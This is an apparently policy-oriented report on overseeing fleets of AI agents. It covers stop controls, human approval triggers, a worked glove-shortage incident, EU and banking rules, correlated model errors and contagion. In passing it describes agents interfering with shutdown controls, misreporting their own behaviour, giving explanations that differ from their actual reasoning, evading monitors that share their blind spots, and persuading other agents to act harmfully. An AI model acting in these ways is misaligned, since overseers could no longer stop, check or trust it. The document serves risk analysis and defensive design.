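Runtime assurance means checking that an agent still behaves as it did when it passed the release gate. An agent that has memory can change a great deal without any update, and one false entry may affect its decisions for months. The agent developer checks new information before the agent stores it, and saves earlier versions of the memory so that the deployer can restore them. The deployer keeps sessions separate and decides when staff intervene, while the cloud platform clears temporary data when a session ends. Monitoring must run independently of the agent, because a faulty agent may report its own behaviour incorrectly.

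Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't interfere with these controls. The agent developer therefore puts the stop mechanism outside the software through which the model plans and acts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends the same separation in a case study of OpenClaw.

A complete shutdown can also do harm, for example by interrupting the flow of supplies to hospitals. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework escalates from slowing the agent down, to cutting it off from sensitive resources, to shutting it down permanently in critical cases. The deployer chooses when to use each response. Whoever controls the agent's environment, whether the deployer, the cloud platform or both, is responsible for reversing the effects.

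Legibility means that people can understand an agent's decisions. A complete log of 3,000 tool calls may still be useless to a pharmacist who wants to know why the agent chose a particular drug. The agent developer should turn the record into a clear account of the plan, the evidence and the rules that applied. The deployer chooses which decisions to flag to people as they happen. The main difficulty is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, as Anthropic's researchers have found, so an explanation can be easy to follow but wrong.

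The last principle is human oversight, with decision points chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. The agent developer builds the means for the agent to pause and ask a human, and the deployer decides when the agent must do so. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, lists four triggers for human approval.

| Trigger | Possible rule for the purchasing agent |
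|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | A pharmacist approves every order for a critical drug |
| Irreversible action | A buyer approves any large order that the supplier won't cancel |
| Outlier behaviour | A buyer approves any order for more than twice the usual quantity |
| Boundary set by the user | A buyer approves every substitute product |

Requiring more approvals doesn't always improve safety. In responses to a US government consultation, both Perplexity and Anthropic warned that people who see constant requests begin to approve them without scrutiny. If the hospital group's logs showed buyers approving substitutes within two seconds, the group would have good reason to doubt that the check worked. It could reserve approval for substitutes that affect patient care and review the others in batches.

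### An incident, a rollback and retirement

Suppose the hospitals use 400 boxes of gloves a week and have 800 in stock. Every week the agent orders 40 cases of ten boxes. Then the supplier starts selling gloves by the single box under the same product code. The agent's memory still lists 40 as the usual quantity, so the agent orders 40 boxes instead of 400. The order costs a tenth of the normal amount, well below every spending limit, and the outlier rule covers only unusually large orders. Ten days later, a storeroom manager finds less than a week's supply on the shelves.

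The manager pauses the agent's orders to that supplier and lets its other orders continue. The logs show when the deliveries changed and that three other products have the same error. The software company restores an earlier version of the agent's memory and corrects the pack sizes, while the hospital group cancels the mistaken orders that are still open. A buyer still has to replace the missing gloves quickly, probably at a higher price.

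The hospital group and the software company then use what they have learned to change earlier decisions and guard against another shortage. The software company redesigns the catalogue tool so that it always reports the pack size. The hospital group adds changed pack sizes to its release tests and doesn't restart orders to the supplier until the agent passes. It also extends the outlier rule to unusually small orders, and for a month a buyer approves every order the agent places with that supplier.

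The process is a lifecycle because evidence from one stage is used to change decisions at another. Syed and colleagues propose a formal version with six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has its own expected evidence and a decision gate. They say nobody has yet tested empirically whether it works.

The hospital group sees the glove shortage as a local failure, but the software company may have sold the same agent to 50 other groups that buy from the same supplier. They could all run short within days of each other and compete for the same emergency stock. The software company could spot the pattern if its customers report the error and it compares the reports.

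Eventually the hospital group replaces the agent. The ten principles don't cover retirement. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work, but say it should involve deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving audit records. A forgotten background task could keep ordering gloves every week after the new agent had started placing its own orders.

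### Which principles rest on mature practice

The design principles have the firmest basis. Least privilege, identity checks and logging all come from conventional computer security, so developers can adapt existing tools. For example, researchers have proposed extensions to the standards behind "Log in with Google" that would give agents their own credentials. Bengio and colleagues find that governments and companies agree most about the design stage. Some details are new, such as how to identify agents that exist for only a few seconds.

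Techniques for testing and release are less established, and multi-agent stability is among the newest principles. Supply chains for agents are also unsettled. They include the remote services, tool descriptions, memory stores and communication protocols an agent relies on. Current practice treats tools as fixed, but a tool's owner can change it after the deployer has finished testing, and the glove shortage began with such a change.

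Safeguards for agents in use are unevenly developed. Developers know how to isolate a session or build a stop control, but whether they can reverse an action depends on what has happened outside the computer. Legibility and human oversight are long-standing demands in AI governance, but the methods for meeting them have known weaknesses, including unreliable explanations and tired reviewers.

Safeguards that limit what a single agent can do are the most mature, and those for groups of agents and their shared components are the least. Limiting each agent still helps against systemic risk, because a compromised agent with few permissions has fewer ways to spread the problem to other agents. It helps much less against common exposure, where many agents have the same weakness, because each affected agent can still cause harm within its own permissions.

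The principles also acknowledge limits. They address agents that malfunction or that someone misuses or compromises, but not an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it yet effectively pursues the wrong goal, or harm that spreads through society to people who had no part in the agent's use.

### Agents that deal with other organisations

The safeguards available to a deployer depend partly on whose agents its own agent interacts with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers according to the rules that the interacting agents share.

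Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, so the hospital group can stop its forecasting and purchasing agents at any time. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the rules of a shared environment, such as an online marketplace for medical supplies. The group can switch off its own agent there, but it needs the marketplace or the supplier to deal with a faulty sales agent. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. The group can restrict what its own agent does, but broader safeguards depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

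Reid and colleagues expect new kinds of failure at each tier, and no existing organisation is responsible for some of the risks they identify. Before releasing an agent, a deployer can use the tiers to work out which safeguards would stop working if the agent dealt with outsiders. The hospital group might allow the agent to buy on a marketplace whose operator can suspend a faulty seller, but forbid it to negotiate with unknown agents elsewhere.

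Knowledge of an agent's risks, like control, can be divided among several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a firm may not know about a risk in an agent it uses. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. In the glove example, the supplier knew that the pack size had changed, the software company knew how the agent's memory worked, and the hospital group knew how many gloves it needed, but nobody knew all three.

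Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm that uses the agent mainly responsible, but give developers and other suppliers duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems better than making the firm answer alone for faults it can't see, but it is more complicated because a regulator would have to work out what each party could have prevented. Microsoft, which develops AI and runs a large cloud platform, funded the research, though the proposal would extend duties to companies like it.

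### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act turns several of the principles into legal duties, but only for high-risk AI systems. The category covers listed uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Four articles match the lifecycle most closely:

- Article 9 requires a continuous process for finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life, starting with its design.
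- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stop it, and override or reverse its output.
- Article 72 requires the developer to monitor the system after it goes on the market, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

Article 9 also requires the developer to use the information from this monitoring when it reassesses risks. A developer that learned of a fault that appeared during use would have to consider it in the next assessment, much as the hospital group used the glove shortage to change its tests.

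The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category even then, because buying supplies isn't on the Act's list. Logs could therefore be compulsory for the hospital's triage system but not for its purchasing agent. Singapore's framework isn't binding, but it deals with agents specifically. It recommends limited permissions, an identity for each agent, continued checks after release and human approval of significant actions, and it warns of failures that spread from one agent to another.

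### Banking: supervising each firm and the whole system

Banking already has supervisors at both levels. Some examine individual banks, and others watch for threats to the financial system as a whole.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models but left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing quickly (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). In November, the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI.

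The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence sets no new requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework still gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask about.

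The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The suggested components that Morrison Foerster summarises cover much of the lifecycle, including approval at meaningful checkpoints, tested plans for suspension and recovery, and compliance until retirement. They also include considering dependencies between systems and reporting concentrations internally. But the OCC doesn't ask banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk or to add up its risks across categories. A bank could therefore manage the AI in its lending, payments and customer service separately and not notice that all three depended on one model.

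The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report of June 10, 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes twelve non-binding practices. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the practices, which cover areas such as board oversight and accountability, model selection, data governance, performance management, human oversight and cyber risk. Regulators said that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks for the financial system, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

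The FSB recognises that people can't review everything agents do at scale, and it points banks towards using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Such monitoring could keep pace with many agents, but it could also create another common exposure, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. Using a different model for monitoring would reduce this risk, although different models can share weaknesses too.

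The FSB published its final guidance in October, again with twelve practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). It wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval (Reuters, 2026, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). Singapore's framework takes a similar approach.

The practices are meant for individual firms, and the FSB (2026) reasons that responsible adoption by firms also reduces risks to financial stability. That is plausible for faults that a careful bank can find and contain, but less convincing for banks' shared exposure to the same model. A supervisor could discover that exposure by asking every bank which model its agents use.

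## Why many systems built on one model may fail together

Suppose twenty banks all use agents built on the same model. How much this matters depends on whether the banks' losses would average out. Car insurers rely on averaging. A few drivers crash each year and most don't, so the cost per driver barely changes. But if an earthquake damages every car in a city, having more customers there doesn't help the insurer.

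### The common-exposure theorem

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this point for fleets of AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. They measure danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5%, an analyst ranks all possible outcomes by loss, keeps the worst 5% by probability and averages them. In simplified form, the proof runs as follows:

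1. Each agent's loss has a shared part and a part of its own. With probability p, a fault in the common model costs every agent an amount M. The agent's own losses are independent of other agents' losses and average m.
2. In a large fleet, the agents' own losses average out at about m per agent.
3. The shared loss doesn't average out, because it is the same for every agent. The average loss per agent is therefore about m in normal times and M + m when the shared fault strikes.
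4. If p is 5% or less, every case with the shared fault is among the worst 5%. These cases make up a fraction p ÷ 0.05 of the worst 5%, so the expected shortfall is M × p ÷ 0.05 + m. The ordinary expected loss is only M × p + m.

Neither formula depends on the number of agents, so a larger fleet is no safer against the shared fault. If a fault has a probability of 1%, each agent loses 100 when it occurs, and there are no other losses, the expected loss per agent is 1. But the fault occurs in one-fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the average loss per agent in those cases is 20.

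If each agent instead has its own independent 1% chance of losing 100, the expected loss per agent is still 1, but the bad cases become milder as the fleet grows.

| Agents in the fleet | Average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases, independent faults | The same, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 20 |

Nagaraj and Lee give a similar example with a 3% chance of a shared fault, an expected loss of 0.18 and an expected shortfall of 0.75. In their simulations of up to 2,048 agents, the shortfall settled at 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real fleets. They call their parameters illustrative and do not solve the problem of estimating real ones, which is hard because the historical record may contain one fleet-wide failure or none. The theorem also assumes a shared fault, so it shows how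 much such a fault would matter but not how likely one is.

One remedy is to spread the fleet across several models. Suppose two models each run half the agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of a fault. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is still 20, because faults are half as large but about twice as common. With ten models, it falls to about 11. But even with two models, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases falls from 100 to about 50. The 5% measure therefore understates the benefit of two models, since the firms that still work can serve the customers of those that don't.

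Nagaraj and Lee point out that a provider can also limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a small part of the fleet first. If 5% of the agents receive the update and the provider catches the fault there, the average loss per agent is 5 instead of 100, and the expected shortfall drops from 20 to 1. This doesn't help if the fault goes undetected until every agent has the new version.

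### Whether different models make different mistakes

The calculation for ten models assumes that their faults are independent. Researchers have tested the related assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes, and found it only partly true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies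 and had different designs, which suggests that models' errors could become more alike as models improve.

A firm gains less from polling several models when the models make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

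*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave for 568 yes-or-no questions with already known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost as one.

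Part of that 0.77 arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. If one forecaster answered 30% to every question and another always answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had no information in common. Spiro also found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated.

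*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) provides a useful measurement for a firm that has one model check another. It reports how often pairs of models both accepted a false claim when judging the same set of true and false claims. If both models have error rate e and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims they both accept is e² + r × e × (1 − e). With error rates of 10%, both models would accept 1% of false claims if their errors were uncorrelated, 3.3% if the correlation were 0.26, and 4.2% if it were 0.36.

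Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, across 15 models and five datasets. They used simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second type of classifier, the rate was lower for same-family pairs, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. A bank therefore can't assume that a monitoring model from a different company will catch many more mistakes. Choosing a more accurate monitor may help more. In the example with 10% error rates, cutting both rates to 7% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 2.8%.

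Shared training data is one likely cause of shared mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task. So agents may fail alike even when they run on different models, and sharing a model does not guarantee that they will.

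*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically whether a developer can train several models on one dataset so that they fail on different cases. This can work if the failures come from random choices made during training, because another run may make different choices. But if the data contain no examples of a rare kind of case, every model may get it wrong, and the remedy is more independent data.

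### The dispute over measurement

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two unrelated models each miss 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. Each model misses 40% overall, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both models to miss the same question 16% of the time. They would do so 25% of the time, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the models shared a flaw.

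*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, accounting for difficulty. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study of the leaderboards.

Correcting for question difficulty can hide a blind spot that every model shares. Researchers usually identify hard questions by counting how many models miss them, so the questions in the blind spot look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, but their similarity appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour. They don't claim to know whether the models on one of the leaderboards miss the same questions because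 they share flaws or because those questions are hard.

The dispute matters more to the choice of remedy than to the size of the loss. If thousands of agents mishandle the same unusual invoice, their owners lose money whether the cause is a flaw the agents share or a confusing invoice. But switching some of the agents to another model would help if the cause is a shared flaw, and might not if the invoice is confusing.

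All of these studies measure how similarly models answer questions. A fleet-wide failure also requires the agents to meet the same difficult case at about the same time and to have permission to do something harmful in response. The measurements make it unsafe to assume that different models fail independently, but they don't give a value for p in the theorem.

### How a better algorithm can make decisions worse

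Sharing an algorithm can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) calls it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

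Suppose two firms are each choosing among two strong candidates and one weak one. The shared algorithm ranks the weak candidate first 10% of the time, second 60% and last 30%. Each firm's staff, judging independently of the other firm's, rank the weak candidate first 30% of the time, second 35% and last 35%. Neither method favours one strong candidate over the other.

A firm hiring alone does better with the algorithm, whose first choice is strong 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the staff. But if both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and the weak candidate gets a job 70% of the time. If both rely on their staff, the weak candidate gets a job about 63% of the time, because the firm that chooses second has a fresh opinion instead of the algorithm's second choice. Once both use the algorithm, neither will switch back to its staff unless the other does too, since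 its chance of a strong hire would fall from 65% to about 64%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, two firms can make worse hires overall by both switching to the same algorithm, even though it is more accurate than their staff. However accurate the staff are, such an algorithm exists, and both firms would rationally adopt it. The effect depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it would be most relevant to agents that compete for something scarce, such as purchasing agents all trying to buy the best supplier's stock.

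### The case against worrying about monoculture

The later paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers three groups of objections to monoculture, mainly as they apply to hiring, and concludes that it is less of a problem than its opponents suppose.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection to monoculture, that one algorithm could shut the same people out everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives the objection some support. Each of 20 simulated firms interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the main concern is who gets a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten are left without one whether the firms use one algorithm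 or 90. A single algorithm might be biased against a particular group, but many algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, even if none of them ranks that group last. Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to think that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject objections about people's control over their own prospects. One objection is that a single algorithm leaves a rejected applicant no way to improve. They reply that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that a system with many algorithms rewards people who can afford to send more applications. The opposite objection is that everyone will learn to game a single test, but with several tests an applicant might do best by gaming just one. They therefore think these considerations count both for and against a single algorithm.

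Hedden and Raghavan partly accept the objections about information. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, so separate algorithms can pick better candidates than a single algorithm of similar quality. A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of people and never learn how good others are, which they consider perhaps the strongest objection. In their simulations of repeated hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, firms with separate information made better choices than firms that shared one equally good source. But Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks.

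Their main reply is that a single system can be an ensemble, which combines the estimates of many algorithms. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates with one ordinary algorithm, with a separate algorithm at each firm, and with an ensemble that averaged the separate algorithms' estimates. The ensemble chose the best candidates, with the separate algorithms close behind and the single algorithm further back. In the repeated-hiring simulations, the ensemble again chose better candidates than the separate algorithms and produced about as much information on who the best candidates were.

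Hedden and Raghavan admit that an ensemble may be impractical because someone has to collect and pay for all the separate information. The separate algorithms in their simulations also make independent errors. Real models' errors weren't independent in the majority vote on Colombian law, so the vote did worse than the best single model.

Much of this defence depends on the number of jobs being fixed. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, and firms that agree on the best candidate still can't all hire the same person. The same is roughly true of lending, if banks have a fixed amount to lend. No such limit applies to simultaneous failures. If a faulty update makes 10,000 agents delete their firms' records, all 10,000 firms can lose them on the same day, and no other firm gains any. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work because those fields have a different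 structure. Their argument is a good reason to be sceptical of broad claims about unfair exclusion, but it doesn't affect the common-exposure theorem.

Combining several models in an ensemble wouldn't remove the exposure either. The ensemble could prevent some failures by outvoting a faulty model, if the other models didn't make the same mistake. But a fault in the software that combines the answers would affect every firm using that ensemble.

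### One model to inspect and repair

A shared model does have a practical advantage, because evaluators have only one model to check. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when results depend directly on one algorithm than when they emerge from many. The same applies to other faults. When an evaluator reports a dangerous error in a model that 10,000 firms use, the developer can protect all of them by repairing it. If the firms used 50 different models, somebody would have to test and repair each one, and the smaller developers might not have the staff.

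In the theorem, better inspection lowers p, the chance of the shared fault, but a fault that does occur still affects every agent. If extra testing cut p from 1% to 0.1%, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would fall from 20 to 2. To bring that loss down to 1, the level that a huge fleet with independent faults approaches, p would have to fall to 0.05%, a twentieth of its original value. This standard is demanding but perhaps unfair, because real alternatives to a shared model aren't fully independent.

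The advantage is therefore greatest for faults that testers can find before any damage occurs, and smallest for those that appear only under rare conditions. An update that fixes one fault everywhere can also introduce another everywhere. Releasing the update in stages reduces that risk, but if it closes a security hole, the last agents to receive it stay open to attack until they do.

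## Why autonomy and interaction may spread harm

A fault in a shared model can affect thousands of firms, even if their agents never communicate. Harm can also spread when every agent runs on a different model, either because nobody checks an agent's actions in time or because agents pass problems to one another.

### What an approval step changes

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents:

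expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Removing approval steps affects all three factors. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Over T actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^T. The chance of a harmful action between checks is therefore about 1% if a person checks every 10 actions, 9.5% if they check every 100, and 63% if they check every 1,000.

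Severity depends on how much of the damage people notice in time and can repair. If staff notice half of the harmful actions in time and can repair the damage from 80% of those, 60% of the damage remains. When no one approves an AI's actions beforehand, staff rely on alarms and logs and may notice harm too late.

An agent may have permissions that it rarely uses, such as the right to delete backups. Once human approval is removed, a mistake or an attack can lead the agent to delete them without anyone having to confirm the deletion. This risk arises even though the agent has gained no new permissions and its blast radius on paper is unchanged.

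The three factors also tend to get worse together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated customer-service agents that take 12 important actions per session, with attackers targeting 3% of sessions. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the average value of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. The inputs are invented, but the gap between the two figures shows why a firm shouldn't estimate the factors separately and assume they are unrelated.

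*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) isolates the effect of automation by calculating expected loss as the product of three factors: the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average loss when harm occurs. If every failed output that the system carries out does harm, the second factor is the chance that the system carries out a given failed output. A reviewer who stops 80% of failed outputs would then cut the expected loss by 80%, with no improvement in the model.

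Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error reactivated old code. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, and estimate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million. These figures are weak evidence for either remedy, because Srivastava and Sah chose the size of each improvement and inferred the chance of failure from a single loss. They also assume that automation doesn't change how often the system fails, but note that this may be wrong if, for example, an automated system handles more decisions and so encounters more unusual cases.

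### Perrow's account of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how small faults combine into large accidents. He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so people have few chances to stop the process or find a substitute for what failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix problems, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some serious accidents are inevitable however careful its operators are.

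A fleet of agents can be both complex and tightly coupled. Agents affect one another through shared files, tools and messages, and can act within seconds. The hospital group's purchasing and forecasting agents, for example, could push each other's figures up even if neither malfunctioned. An approval step provides slack, so removing it tightens the coupling. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. An AI monitor that can pause agents might pause all of them by mistake.

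Other researchers, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, found that some complex, tightly coupled operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, have very few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, backup staff and a culture of reporting mistakes. Perrow's theory also lacks an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so it can't predict how often a fleet of agents will fail. It is more useful as a guide to design, since a firm that can't simplify its agents' interactions can still add delays and approvals.

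### How far a compromise can spread

Contagion depends mainly on b, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent spreads the problem while most of the fleet is still healthy. If b is below 1, each round of new cases is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak dies out. If b is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of healthy agents.

Nagaraj and Lee borrow a formula from the study of epidemics to calculate the share of the fleet finally reached, S. In a large fleet with random links, an agent has on average b × S links through which an affected agent would pass on the problem. The chance that it has no such link is exp(−bS), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Agents with no such link are the ones that escape, and they make up 1 − S of the fleet. Therefore:

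S = 1 − exp(−bS)

If b is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the outbreak reaches a negligible share of a large fleet. If b is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution.

Suppose a compromise can spread between agents by two routes. The first is technical. Each agent shares passwords or tools with four others, and each of these links has a 20% chance of passing on a compromise, so a compromised agent spreads it to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others on average. The second is persuasion. Each agent can message 14 others, and a compromised agent persuades 5% of them to take a harmful action, which adds 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 others on average. Neither route alone can sustain an outbreak because both averages are below one. An outbreak starting with a single agent would reach an average of about five agents by the technical route alone, or about three by persuasion alone, however large the fleet.

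The routes together give b = 1.5. An outbreak from one agent still dies out early about 42% of the time, but one that takes hold reaches about 58% of the fleet, or 5,800 of 10,000 agents. A firm that tested only its technical links would have measured b = 0.8 and wrongly concluded that its fleet was safe.

Nagaraj and Lee note that adding the routes assumes an agent persuaded by another agent can spread the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak is possible only when one route alone exceeds 1. Neither does in the example, so an outbreak that started with a technical compromise would reach about 17 agents on average instead of thousands. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents usually could spread a problem both ways in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often writing to a file that other agents read. They recommend the sum as the more cautious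 test.

Technical attacks and persuasion need different safeguards. Separate passwords and isolated tools help limit technical attacks. To limit persuasion, developers can help agents distinguish their owner's instructions from another agent's text, and ensure that another agent's request doesn't carry the owner's authority. A firm can also restrict which agents may message each other. Using several models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks, because an attacker tailors an exploit to particular software but a persuasive message to a task. Nagaraj and Lee see no reason to expect such a message to fail on a different model, though they leave that question to experiment.

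Splitting the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak with one starting point to about 5.8% of all agents. This limit holds only if both routes stop at each group's border, and an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group can exceed it.

Real fleets differ from the random network that the formula assumes. A coordinating agent with hundreds of links makes spread easier. An outbreak has fewer new targets when agents share tools with the same few agents they message. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of 4,000 agents match the formula closely but use the same assumptions. Estimating b for a real fleet remains an open problem.

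### Agents that follow one another

Agents can also make a problem worse by copying one another. Suppose a false report makes each trading agent in a fleet sell 100 shares, and each agent also sells half as many shares as the others sell on average. After the first 100, each agent sells another 50, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If r is the fraction of the others' average that each agent copies, here 0.5, the total effect is 1/(1 − r) times the initial one. Economists call this factor the social multiplier. With r = 0.8, each agent would sell 500 shares.

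Nagaraj and Lee caution that interaction of this kind amplifies a shock but doesn't by itself create one. If agents make only independent mistakes, these average out across a large fleet. When the agents follow one another, the average loss rises but hardly changes from day to day, so the fleet has no exceptionally bad days. Anyone who argues that agents are a systemic risk because they communicate therefore has to explain which shock the communication would amplify.

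Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents follow one another more closely under stress, for example when they are short of time or unsure of their own evidence. If so, the result changes. In their example, no two agents share a model or any other component. The strength of following is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average loss per agent rises from 0.17 units in normal conditions to 0.38 under stress. Over the worst 5% of cases it is 0.29, well above the overall average of 0.17, even though each agent's own mistakes are independent.

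Using different models wouldn't reduce this risk, because the agents don't share a model to begin with. Dividing them into groups that can't observe each other would help, but the risk would fall slowly as the number of groups grew. With 16 groups, about a fifth of the extra risk would remain, and even that assumes stress hits each group independently, whereas a market-wide panic would hit all of them.

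Researchers have begun to measure how closely agents follow one another, but according to Nagaraj and Lee, no experiment has tested the conjecture that they do so more under stress. They suggest repeating the existing experiments while giving agents less time, conflicting information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If agents don't follow one another more closely under these conditions, only the ordinary multiplier applies.

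A hidden common fault, contagion and following can all make losses rise together, so a firm can't identify the cause from its total losses alone. It could learn more by changing which agents can communicate and comparing the results.

### Can monitoring replace prevention?

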